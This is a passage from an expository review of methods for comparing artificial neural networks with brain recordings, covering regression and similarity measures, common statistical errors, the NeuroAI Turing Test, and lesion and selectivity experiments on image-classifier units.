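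One-to-one matching requires both populations to be the same size, which is unrealistic even for two brains, since the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) relaxes this requirement by giving every unit an equal share of weight to distribute among the neurons, with every neuron receiving an equal total. If a layer has two units and the brain area has four neurons, each unit might match two neurons. The method finds the distribution of weight that gives the highest average correlation between matched pairs. It still pairs individual responses and doesn't combine several units to predict one neuron's response.

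A less drastic option is to keep the weighted sum but require most weights to be zero and the rest to be positive. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights, instead of their squares, makes many of them exactly zero. Prince and colleagues used this method to predict responses in the human brain regions that respond most to faces, places, bodies and written words. They predicted each region only from units with the same preference. The correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over eight people, was 0.58 for one face region, 0.69 for a place region, 0.48 for a body region and 0.28 for a word region.

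The constraint against negative weights matters because units that prefer places tend to respond weakly to faces. Ordinary regression can make them good predictors of a face region by giving them negative weights. When Prince and colleagues removed the constraints, units with any of the four preferences predicted any of the regions reasonably well. With the constraints, the units with the matching preference nearly always predicted each region best.

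### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, which compares how the two systems treat pairs of stimuli, needs no fitted weights. Researchers often compute the difference between two patterns of activity as 1 minus their correlation, then correlate the brain area's list of differences with the layer's. Here is an invented example with three images:

| Pair of images | Brain area | Layer A | Layer B |
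|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cat and chair | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Dog and chair | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the brain area, the cat and the dog produce similar patterns and the chair produces a different one. The same is true in layer A, and its pairwise differences correlate with the brain area's at 0.95. In layer B, the cat and the dog are the most different pair, and the correlation is −0.99. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of images, and the 515 test images that Prince and colleagues used yield 132,355 pairs.

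Representational similarity analysis treats two populations as the same if the differences between each population's responses to different stimuli follow the same pattern, whichever units or neurons produce them. It is stricter than regression in one respect, because every unit contributes to the differences, whereas regression can give irrelevant units weights close to zero. A layer that contains the right features among many others might therefore predict individual neurons well but match the brain area poorly in representational similarity. Measures that ignore different properties of the responses can also rank models differently, so researchers need a reason for choosing one.

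### Choosing the map by comparing animals

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, turned the thought experiment about two animals into a way of choosing the map. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's maps. For example, the set of one-to-one matchings is stricter than the set of weighted sums, which includes every one-to-one matching and many other maps. Researchers estimate this class from real animals, then apply the same kind of map between a model and an animal.

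A good map has to make the same brain area look alike in different animals without making different areas look alike too. Thobani and colleagues combined both requirements in one score:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the average difference between recordings from the same area in different animals, and *b* is the average difference between recordings from different areas. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A map that is too strict might raise *b* to 0.9 but also raise *a* to 0.7, which lowers the score to 0.22. A strict map therefore doesn't always distinguish areas well, because it can fail to match recordings from the same area.

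The team first tested this on artificial "animals", networks with the same architecture that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They could record every unit's response to 10,000 images, so they knew exactly what each map missed. Ridge regression predicted the middle layers of one network from another only moderately well. But a linear map almost perfectly related the units' weighted sums, which the function *f* converts to activity. The disagreement came from *f*, which in these networks was ln(1 + *e*ˣ), a smooth version of the usual threshold.

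They therefore built a map that undoes *f* in the first network, takes weighted sums, and applies *f* again to predict the second. This map was more accurate than ridge regression and better at distinguishing layers. They also tried a seven-layer network as the map, trained on a million sets of responses. This network was not substantially more accurate than the first map, and it made layers harder to distinguish. Soft matching was less accurate than ridge regression and worse at distinguishing layers.

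The results for real brains were similar, but the evidence is weaker. In recordings from 31 mice viewing 118 images, a version of the new map that only approximates *f* again predicted the same area in another mouse better than ridge regression did, and soft matching did worst. In fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, ridge regression was the best map between people for both accuracy and separation. Allowing for *f* made no clear difference, perhaps because each voxel combines the activity of so many neurons. Sparse weights, with or without a positivity constraint, did worse than ridge regression. This suggests that they are too strict for comparing whole areas, but it doesn't undermine their use by Prince and colleagues, who wanted to know whether particular units correspond to particular regions.

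When the approach is applied to models, the model must predict the brain and the brain must predict the model, because either of two animals can be used to predict the other. Thobani and colleagues illustrate this with topographic networks, which are trained so that units close together on a simulated sheet tend to respond alike. These networks predicted human brain responses about as well as ordinary networks did. Predicting the units from brain responses separated the networks more clearly and favoured those with an intermediate strength of this spatial constraint. A model can predict the brain well even if it has many features that the brain lacks, because the regression can give them no weight, but those features lower the model's score when its units are predicted from brain responses.

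However, a poor prediction from brain to model might also mean that the relevant neurons were not recorded. Noise in the brain responses also lowers the prediction score, because these responses are now the predictors and the standard ceiling corrects only for noise in the responses being predicted. The estimate of the transform class is also provisional. Thobani and colleagues compared a few existing methods and a new one, and they expect a stricter map, which mixes only certain groups of neurons, to do better.

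### Common errors

The most damaging error is leakage, where information about the test responses gets into the training data. It happens easily with films and speech, because both the stimulus and the noise change slowly. If researchers assign moments to the training and test sets at random, many test moments fall right next to nearly identical training moments. Maier and colleagues recommend testing on continuous blocks, separated from the training data by gaps long enough for the correlation to die out. They also advise filtering the two sets separately, since a filter can spread information across the boundary. Photographs can cause the same trouble if near-duplicates end up in both sets. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) took a related precaution by rescaling the test responses with the mean and spread of the training set.

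Another problem is having too few stimuli. Maier and colleagues judged 100 or 200 images too few to fit a meaningful ridge regression from many thousands of predictors. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that having only 118 images limited their scores for mice. Dividing by the noise ceiling doesn't correct for this, because the ceiling is calculated for a model whose weights are already correct. For the mouse data, Thobani and colleagues fitted the weights separately to two halves of the repeats and also corrected for disagreement between the two sets of predictions. This accounts for noise in the training responses, but not for the small number of images.

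Experimenters with limited recording time therefore have to choose between more stimuli and more repeats. Höfling and colleagues used a dataset in which ten people saw each of 1,000 training clips three times and each of 102 test clips ten times. The training set is varied enough to estimate many weights, and the test set is repeated enough to give a precise score.

Choosing the layer on the test data can also inflate a score. Suppose 15 layers all have a true score of 0.50, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will be about 0.535 on average. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because all the layers are tested on the same images and their errors are partly shared, but it still favours networks with more layers. Choosing *α* on the test data causes the same bias. Taking the highest of several estimated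 noise ceilings inflates the ceiling, which makes the model look worse. Maier and colleagues recommend choosing between ceiling estimates on separate validation data.

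## What a high prediction score leaves open

A model can get a high score with no leakage and a correct noise ceiling, and still work differently from the brain. A high score shows that weighted sums of a layer's units carry much of the information in the recorded responses. Many different layers can score highly, including layers that have no units in common.

### Why the score cannot single out units

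Let *M* be a table of a layer's activity, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let *c* be the list of weights fitted to one neuron. The predictions are then *Mc*. Now replace the layer with *MQ*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. Each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the inverse matrix *Q*⁻¹ recovers the old units from the new. With *Q*⁻¹*c* as the new weights, the predictions are

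(*MQ*)(*Q*⁻¹*c*) = *M*(*QQ*⁻¹)*c* = *Mc*

They are identical for every image, including the test images, even though every unit may have changed.

Mixing a layer's units with any invertible matrix *Q* leaves the score from ordinary regression unchanged. Ridge regression also penalises the sum of the squared weights, and this sum stays the same for every set of weights only if *Q* is a rotation, with or without a reflection. Suppose a layer has one unit for roundness, *m*₁, and one for redness, *m*₂, and a neuron's response is 3*m*₁ + *m*₂. One such *Q* replaces the two units with (*m*₁ + *m*₂)/√2 and (*m*₁ − *m*₂)/√2. The weights become 2.83 and 1.41, and their squares add up to 10, as 3² and 1² do. Ridge regression therefore gives both layers the same score, although only the first has a unit for redness. Representational similarity analysis also gives both layers the same result if it uses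 straight-line distances between patterns of activity, because rotations and reflections preserve those distances.

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights distinguishes the two layers, because the absolute weights sum to 3 + 1 = 4 for one and 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24 for the other. Sparse maps are therefore sensitive to individual units. However, they show only which units predict the neuron, and the network may not rely on those units.

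*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* describes a test with real units. The researchers identified the units in each network that were selective for faces, bodies or places, removed them from the set of predictors, and refitted the regression to the human brain regions with the same selectivity. They also predicted each region from the selective units alone. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions. Prince and colleagues had found a closer correspondence, but with sparse, positive weights. In both cases, the researchers changed only the inputs to the regression and left the network intact.

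### Different networks, equal scores

Networks can also differ by much more than a change of units and still get similar scores. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with fMRI responses to 62 images. After training and fitting, all nine matched human IT well.

Höfling and colleagues made a broader comparison of 47 networks, using fMRI from ten people who watched three-second video clips. Twenty-six of the networks shared an architecture and a set of training images but had learned different tasks. The rest had learned, for example, to name objects or actions, match images to captions, or fill in missing parts of a video. The team scored each network on 19 regions of visual cortex. They then repeatedly drew ten people at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the best network's average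 score for each draw. They treated any network whose own average fell within the middle 95 per cent of these scores as equivalent to the best.

In most regions, several networks scored about equally well. V-JEPA 2, which learns from videos without labels, had the highest overall scores. CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions, and VGGT, trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of a scene, scored nearly as high. With ten people, the margin of error is fairly wide, so a larger study might break some of these ties.

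The best networks also predicted people's responses as well as another person's brain did, or better, in almost every region. This comparison favors the networks, because another person's fMRI data are noisy and a network's activity is not. When Höfling and colleagues predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine people's, the standard was substantially higher. There was also more room for improvement in representational similarity analysis, where the largest V-JEPA 2 network reached 0.57 of the brain-to-brain level in V1 and 0.30 in the fusiform face complex, a region that responds strongly to faces.

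To separate the tied networks, the team looked at how each brain region relates to the others. They compared one person's activity in a region with every region in another person, which gives a list of scores, the region's alignment pattern. Here is an invented example for V1:

| Source of the scores | V1 | V2 | Face region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another person | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
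| Layer A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Layer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.96 |

The two layers match V1 equally well, but layer B matches the face region better than it matches V1, which counts against it as a model of V1.

The real patterns were consistent from person to person. In six regions, they also resembled the pattern of nerve-fibre connections, measured separately in 1,065 people, more than expected by chance. No network matched the patterns as closely as people's patterns matched one another, and the V-JEPA 2 networks did poorly for most regions despite their high prediction scores. In most regions, few networks came close to the best on both the prediction score and the pattern match. Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and networks both adapt to the regularities of natural scenes and so develop similar general-purpose features. Those features could produce a moderate prediction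 score even if brains and networks use them differently.

Equal scores can also hide differences within a single region. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used fMRI from eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. A region's response to a photograph is a pattern across its voxels. The team split the repeats into two halves and looked for the dimensions of this pattern that one half reliably predicted in the other. On average, three dimensions accounted for 88.6 per cent of what was reproducible. They then measured how fully the predictions from a network or from another person's brain contain these dimensions. They called this coverage, and it runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

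The team compared trained networks with untrained copies that had random weights. In 29 cases, the two versions' prediction accuracy differed by at most 0.01. In 23 of these, coverage differed by more than it did in 90 per cent of comparisons between equally accurate human brains, and in 21 the trained network had the better coverage. The average advantage was 0.149 in coverage but only 0.0024 in accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, an untrained network would have looked equal to one that could recognise objects. The study examined only V1 to V4, so it doesn't show whether the same happens in IT.

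### Predicting the model from the brain

Thobani and colleagues recommend also testing how well brain responses predict a model's units. Muzellec and Kar (2025) did this in *Reverse Predictivity*, using recordings from macaque IT. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object against varied backgrounds, and 300 of the same objects in stylised forms such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT responses could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

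Part of this asymmetry is explained by the number of dimensions along which a layer's activity varies, since more dimensions leave more to predict from the neurons. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment that altered how activity was spread across dimensions in networks trained without labels. The altered layers varied along fewer dimensions, and the gap between the two directions shrank substantially, mainly because the units became easier to predict from brain activity. Some units may also correspond to neurons that no electrode reached.

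The units that IT predicted best do seem to matter for behaviour. Muzellec and Kar (2025) found in *Beyond One-Way Mapping* that these units were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart. This is still a correlation, now between units and behaviour.

The match also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two macaques that saw the same 1,320 images while viewing passively and while doing a task that required telling objects apart. Networks built for object recognition matched IT less well during the task, though the researchers had expected them to match it better. Timing also matters. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes neurons in macaque face regions that respond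 to any object at first and then rapidly switch to responding only to faces. Units in standard networks keep the same preference throughout. Averaging over the whole response would blend the two stages and hide this difference.

### Features that go together in the stimuli

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object to inferring a shared mechanism from prediction at all. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but has no gears.

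Their more specific concern is that the features of natural images are correlated. Cats have a typical shape and a typical fur, so a unit that responds to the fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to the shape. Researchers can't discover this mismatch with ordinary photographs. They have to separate the two features, for example by giving a cat's outline an elephant's skin. People call the result a cat, but networks often classify it by its texture.

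Bowers and colleagues also describe experiments in which Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch of pixels to photographs of objects. The patch's position depended on the object's category, and networks trained on these photographs learned to classify by the patch. Dujmović and colleagues then compared the networks with recordings from macaque IT. When categories that evoke similar responses in IT had patches close together, the networks scored about as well on representational similarity as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered photographs. Other placements lowered the score. Linear predictivity rose sharply with the patches in any position. The patches indicated only an object's category, but IT responses depend partly on category.

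The experiments prove that a shortcut can produce a high score, but not that most high scores arise this way. In the experiment by Yamins and colleagues, for instance, category can't fully explain the high score, because the correct labels alone predicted IT much worse than the trained network did.

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, and especially by severe tests, which a wrong model would probably fail. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) gives the example of keeping the parts of a figure but swapping which is above and which is below. People then classify the figure differently but the network doesn't, which suggests that it had learned the parts but not the relation between them.

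Language offers similar shortcuts, because words arrive at a certain rate and both speech and brain activity change slowly. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared predictions from language models with predictions from meaningless substitutes, such as random numbers that changed as slowly as the model's activity, or the model's own activity shifted in time. The language models' predictions beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but never beat both the baseline and the best substitute. Further tests, of relations between brain areas and of the effect of removing particular information from the model's features, found no convincing match either. The method could detect a real match, since recordings from one session passed the test of relations when they were used in place of the model for another session.

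Jia presents this as a result about the data analysed, not as a general verdict on language models. The result shows why beating a simple baseline is not enough, but it is weak evidence about high scores in particular, because predicted and measured responses were positively correlated in only 35 of the 414 comparisons.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defend goal-driven models in *Let's move forward*. They argue that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering alternatives, and that studying one phenomenon at a time would fragment the field. They prefer to add new comparisons to the Brain-Score leaderboard. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) also value networks as a general framework for studying both the overall organisation of cognition and individual effects.

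The two sides could compromise by including controlled experiments in leaderboards, provided the scoring preserves the comparison between conditions. Brain-Score already included a behavioural study with 17 kinds of altered image, but Bowers and colleagues point out that the benchmark averaged the results, so the overall score did not show how a network responded to any particular alteration.

A shared feature is also not always a confound. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) respond to the claim that networks predict IT largely by processing the background of an image. They note that IT carries information unrelated to an object's category, so a network that ignored it would be a worse model of IT. Whether a feature is misleading therefore depends on whether the brain also uses it, and prediction on ordinary photographs cannot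 show whether it does.

### When measures and data sets disagree

Researchers have more than 30 ways of comparing populations of units or neurons, as Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. Some are almost the same method under different names, but others answer different questions. Regression tests whether one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, and representational similarity analysis tests whether both organise it the same way. Williams therefore recommends reporting several measures.

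*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) compares how well different networks predict neural activity in the motion area MT. All the networks learned to compress and reconstruct moving images, but only some had a hierarchy of internal variables. The best single predictor was hierarchical, but the two kinds had similar regression scores overall. A stricter measure, which gives a network a higher score when only a few of its internal variables are needed to predict each neuron's activity, distinguished them much more consistently.

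Networks' rankings can change with the set of recordings, even when the measure stays the same. Bowers and colleagues found that networks' scores on Brain-Score's two sets of V1 recordings correlated at only 0.42. One network scored 0.783 on the first set, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, which put it outside the top 110. An average of two such scores is weak evidence of which network is the better model of V1.

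Feather and colleagues argue that measures mostly agree on the larger trends. For instance, trained deep networks predict the visual system better than hand-designed models, whether researchers use regression or representational similarity. This agreement supports broad comparisons between classes of models, but not the claim that the first network on a leaderboard is more like the brain than the tenth.

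Researchers also dispute whether regression simply favours layers that vary along many dimensions. Bowers and colleagues cite a study in which such layers predicted visual cortex better, even after the researchers accounted for the number of units and the type of training. Feather and colleagues cite counterexamples, including a simple recurrent network with few dimensions that predicts activity well in the rodent entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Having more dimensions seems to improve prediction in some comparisons but not to explain all of them.

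### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues propose a standard for how high a score should be, called the NeuroAI Turing Test. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. To pass the NeuroAI version, a model's internal activity must also differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's differs from another's.

A researcher first chooses a measure of distance, *d*, and computes two sets of values:

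brain to brain = {*d*(*Xᵢ*, *Xⱼ*) for every pair of different animals *i* and *j*}

model to brain = {*d*(*Xₘ*, *Xᵢ*) for every animal *i*}

Here *Xᵢ* is the recorded activity of animal *i*, and *Xₘ* is the model's activity for the same stimuli. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. If the distances between brains are about 0.35, a model at about 0.36 would pass and one at 0.60 would not, given enough animals. A model of the whole organism must also match its behaviour.

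By this standard, models of some areas are nearly finished. Feather and colleagues estimate that the best networks match commonly used recordings from macaque IT about 90 per cent as well as the animals match each other, and do nearly as well for mouse visual cortex. Networks fall far short of that level for macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex during a task that involves predicting what will happen next. The researchers conclude that the familiar IT recordings have become too easy to predict and that the field needs harder ones. They do not conclude that anyone has explained object recognition.

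The test is lenient when there are few animals. With three animals and a symmetric distance, each set contains three values. Even if all the model's distances are larger than all the distances between brains, a two-sided rank-sum test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.1. It could therefore never detect a difference at the usual threshold of 0.05, and passing would depend only on the second condition. Feather and colleagues accept that limited recordings can make the test too easy. They also note that a model may surpass the brain-to-brain level because it resembles an average brain more than any individual brain does.

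The result also depends on the chosen measure. With regression, the layers *M* and *MQ* get the same result because the test compares scores that do not reflect the difference between them. Alignment patterns and sparse maps can each rule out some models that regression cannot, but no measure detects every difference.

### Tools and explanations

Höfling and colleagues distinguish a model used as a tool for predicting a brain region's responses from one that explains how the region computes. A tool only needs to be accurate for the stimuli people will use it on, so it doesn't matter if the same V-JEPA 2 layer predicts V1 and much later areas about equally well. This would be a fault in an explanation of V1, because features become more complex along the visual pathway and V1's own features should not be enough to predict the later areas.

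For the same reason, Bertram and colleagues call the network they examined only a "partial digital twin" of the mouse, even though it predicts mouse visual cortex well.

An accurate prediction can also suggest an unnecessary explanation. Networks trained only on text can predict activity in human visual cortex from descriptions of the images, and some researchers concluded that language shapes human vision. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) repeated the comparison with four people and six macaques who saw the same 1,000 photographs, while the networks received written captions. Language models predicted activity in the visual areas of the two species in markedly similar patterns. Macaques have no language, so a good prediction doesn't show that language has shaped human vision. A simpler possibility is that captions describe things that both species see.

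Even if a network and a brain represent the same things, they may have learned to do so differently. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared brain activity with the signals that backpropagation sends through a network during training. They found matching signals in the brain, but the order and location of those signals did not fit what a biological version of backpropagation would produce.

Feather and colleagues see no conflict between prediction and explanation, since researchers can inspect every computation in a network that predicts well and look for the explanation there. But researchers first need to know which parts the network depends on, and they can't learn this by comparing intact systems.

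Suppose a unit in the layer after the roundness and redness units computes 3*m*₁ + *m*₂. In the mixed version of the network, its weights are 2.83 and 1.41, so it computes the same total. For an image with a roundness of 2 and a redness of 0, its output is 6 in both versions. If an experimenter silences the first of the two units that feed into it, the output falls to 0 in the original network and to 2 in the mixed one. The networks respond differently to this lesion even though, when intact, they give the same answer to every image and their two layers have the same linear predictivity for every neuron in the brain.

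The same applies to the units that Muzellec and Kar could not predict from IT. They might be essential for recognising objects, or the network might do just as well without them. To find out, an experimenter has to silence them and test the network again.

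## Removing single units to test what they do

Researchers usually begin by observing what a unit responds to. They might collect the images that activate it most, or generate an image that maximises its activity. If these images all contain dog heads, researchers might call the unit a dog-head detector, but the images don't show whether the network uses it to recognise dogs.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that pictures of a unit's ideal stimulus encourage researchers to assume that the picture is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task, and that its behaviour represents the whole network. Even the first assumption can fail. If a unit responds to images of random noise, the search for its ideal stimulus may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates it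 most.

A selectivity index expresses a unit's preference as a number:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If activity is never negative, the index ranges from 0 (the unit responds equally to every class) to 1 (it responds to only one class).

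The index depends on the ratio of the two averages, so a unit that averages 0.03 and 0.01 also scores 0.5, although it is barely active. The index can also be low for an informative unit. If a unit's activity is always 1.0 for the first of ten classes, 1.1 for the second, and so on up to 1.9, its activity identifies the class exactly, but its index is only 0.15.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read particular information from a network's activity. Researchers freeze the network, record a layer's activity for many labelled images, and train the probe to predict the labels. If it succeeds on new images, the layer contains that information in an accessible form. Alain and Bengio found that probes could read an image's class more easily from deeper layers. The regression that links a layer to a neuron works in much the same way, but predicts the neuron's response instead of a label.

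### A selective unit with no effect

None of these methods shows whether the network uses what a unit represents. Suppose a network has three hidden units, A, B and C, and reports a cat whenever its output is above 0.5:

output = (1 × A) − (1 × B) + (0 × C)

The table lists each unit's activity for three images, then the network's output when intact and after each lesion.

| Image | A | B | C | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without C |
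|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit C responds only to the cat, and its activity equals the output for every image. It has a selectivity index of 1, and a probe could identify cats perfectly from its activity. But its outgoing weight is zero, so silencing it doesn't change the output. Unit A responds equally to the cat and the dog, but silencing it makes the network miss the cat. Unit B doesn't respond to the cat at all, but without it the network classifies the dog as a cat.

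Comparing the network with the brain could lead to the same mistake. If an IT neuron also responded only to cats, ridge regression with a very small penalty would predict its response using weights of about 0.33 for A, −0.33 for B and 0.67 for C, giving the largest weight to the one unit that the network does not use.

Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, but a unit can have little influence for other reasons, and inspecting the weights doesn't always reveal this. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that a large weight can connect two components that are never active on the same text, so the connection plays no role despite its large weight.

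### The lesion procedure

To find out whether a network relies on a unit, an experimenter removes it:

1. Run a set of test images through the intact network, and record its accuracy overall and for each class.
2. Set one unit's activity to zero for every image, without retraining the network.
3. Run the same images again, and subtract the new scores from the old ones to get the deficits.
4. Restore the unit.
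5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every unit in the layer.
6. Compare the units of interest with units chosen at random from the same layer.

In a convolutional network, the experimenter usually sets every copy of a unit to zero at once, which removes the unit's template at every position in the image. Replacing the activity with a value other than zero can give a different deficit. A deficit can also be small because other units carry the same information.

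Recording accuracy separately for each class matters because overall accuracy can hide a severe deficit in one class. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall deficit is the average of the class deficits. If a lesion in a network with 365 classes lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points.

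However, the worst-hit class among hundreds can show a large deficit by chance alone. Suppose a network is tested on 365 classes with 200 images each, and a lesion changes whether it is right on 10 images per class, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. Overall accuracy would hardly move, but the worst-hit class would usually lose at least 4 percentage points. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the worst deficit with the worst deficit after a comparable random lesion.

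### Early experiments on image networks

The 2018 experiments that shaped this debate used image classifiers that are small by current standards. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective units matter more than others. They removed units from a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they compared the selectivity index with how much the network's error on test images rose when the unit was removed.

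In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing other units.

The negative correlation between selectivity and lesion damage may partly reflect depth, since selectivity increased from early to late layers while the damage decreased. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found that most of the negative relationship came from the early layers and that the later layers showed none, so high selectivity did not identify the important units in either.

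Mutual information gave similar results. It measures how much a unit's activity reveals about an image's class, so a unit that responds to several classes can still score high. This suggests that trained networks, like the toy network, contain units whose readable information the network hardly uses. But removing some of those units may have had little effect only because other units carried the same information.

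The study also found that networks rely more on individual units when they memorise their training images. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the team removed more units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood these lesions better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying networks through such units might mislead researchers.

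Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also found that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy, but they saw large drops for particular classes. In one of their networks, a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

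Selectivity predicted these deficits better. Removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. They trained it on units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. It was right about 38 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for random guessing.

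One reason the prediction often failed is that a unit can detect something several classes share. The bed unit, for example, helps the network recognize more than one kind of room. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background mainly hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. A score based on classes describes such units poorly, even when the network clearly depends on them.

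To check that these deficits were specific to units, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activity, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and reversed the rotation. This removes a random mixture of units and leaves the rest of the activity intact. Removing a real unit generally did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a mixture did. The individual units were therefore more specialised than arbitrary mixtures of them, and the deficits were not just the result of picking the worst of many classes. Ordinary regression could not have shown this, because it predicts the same neural responses before and after the rotation.

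Training also affects how much a network depends on single units. Dropout, a common training technique, silences units at random while the network learns. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, removing single units harmed the worst-hit classes much less, although the intact network was also 2 per cent less accurate. Dropout appears to have spread the information about each class over more units. Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well even if only one of them has units whose removal seriously harms a particular class.

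### Changing selectivity during training

Lesioning a trained network shows whether it depends on its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by adding the average selectivity index to the cost function:

cost = classification error − *α* × average selectivity

A negative *α* penalises selectivity and a positive *α* rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos applied this to the hidden layers only, because the output units of a classifier have to be selective.

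In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the average index was 0.35 without any penalty, so a typical unit was about twice as active for its preferred class as for the others. With *α* at −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. With *α* at −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could remove almost all selectivity, reducing it by a factor of about 20, while accuracy fell by around 2 per cent.

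Rewarding selectivity was more harmful. Even the weakest reward lowered accuracy in the Tiny ImageNet network, and the strongest reduced it to about 25 per cent. The networks therefore didn't benefit from more selectivity than ordinary training had produced, and they could often work with less.

The penalty could in principle move selectivity from individual units to mixtures of them instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found also fell as the penalty increased, so selectivity had not simply moved to mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so mixtures of units there may still have been selective even though single units were less so.

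These results are compatible with the deficits that Zhou and colleagues found. A trained network can depend on its bed unit even if another training run would have taught it to recognise bedrooms without one.

They also raise the question of why networks develop selective units that they could do without. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the answer in the first few epochs, or passes through all the training images. They followed 50-layer networks through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

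The team penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with *α* at −20, a much stronger penalty than those that had harmed performance in the earlier study. Networks penalised from the start were clearly less accurate. Those penalised only from the end of the first epoch, or later, did almost as well as networks without the penalty. When the team lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 further epochs.

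Lesions at different stages of training gave similar but less clear results. Ranadive and colleagues removed units one after another, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In two of the three groups of early and middle layers, removing the selective units did more damage early in training than later. But removing units at random did even more damage at every stage. Selective units were more important than random ones only in the last group of layers.

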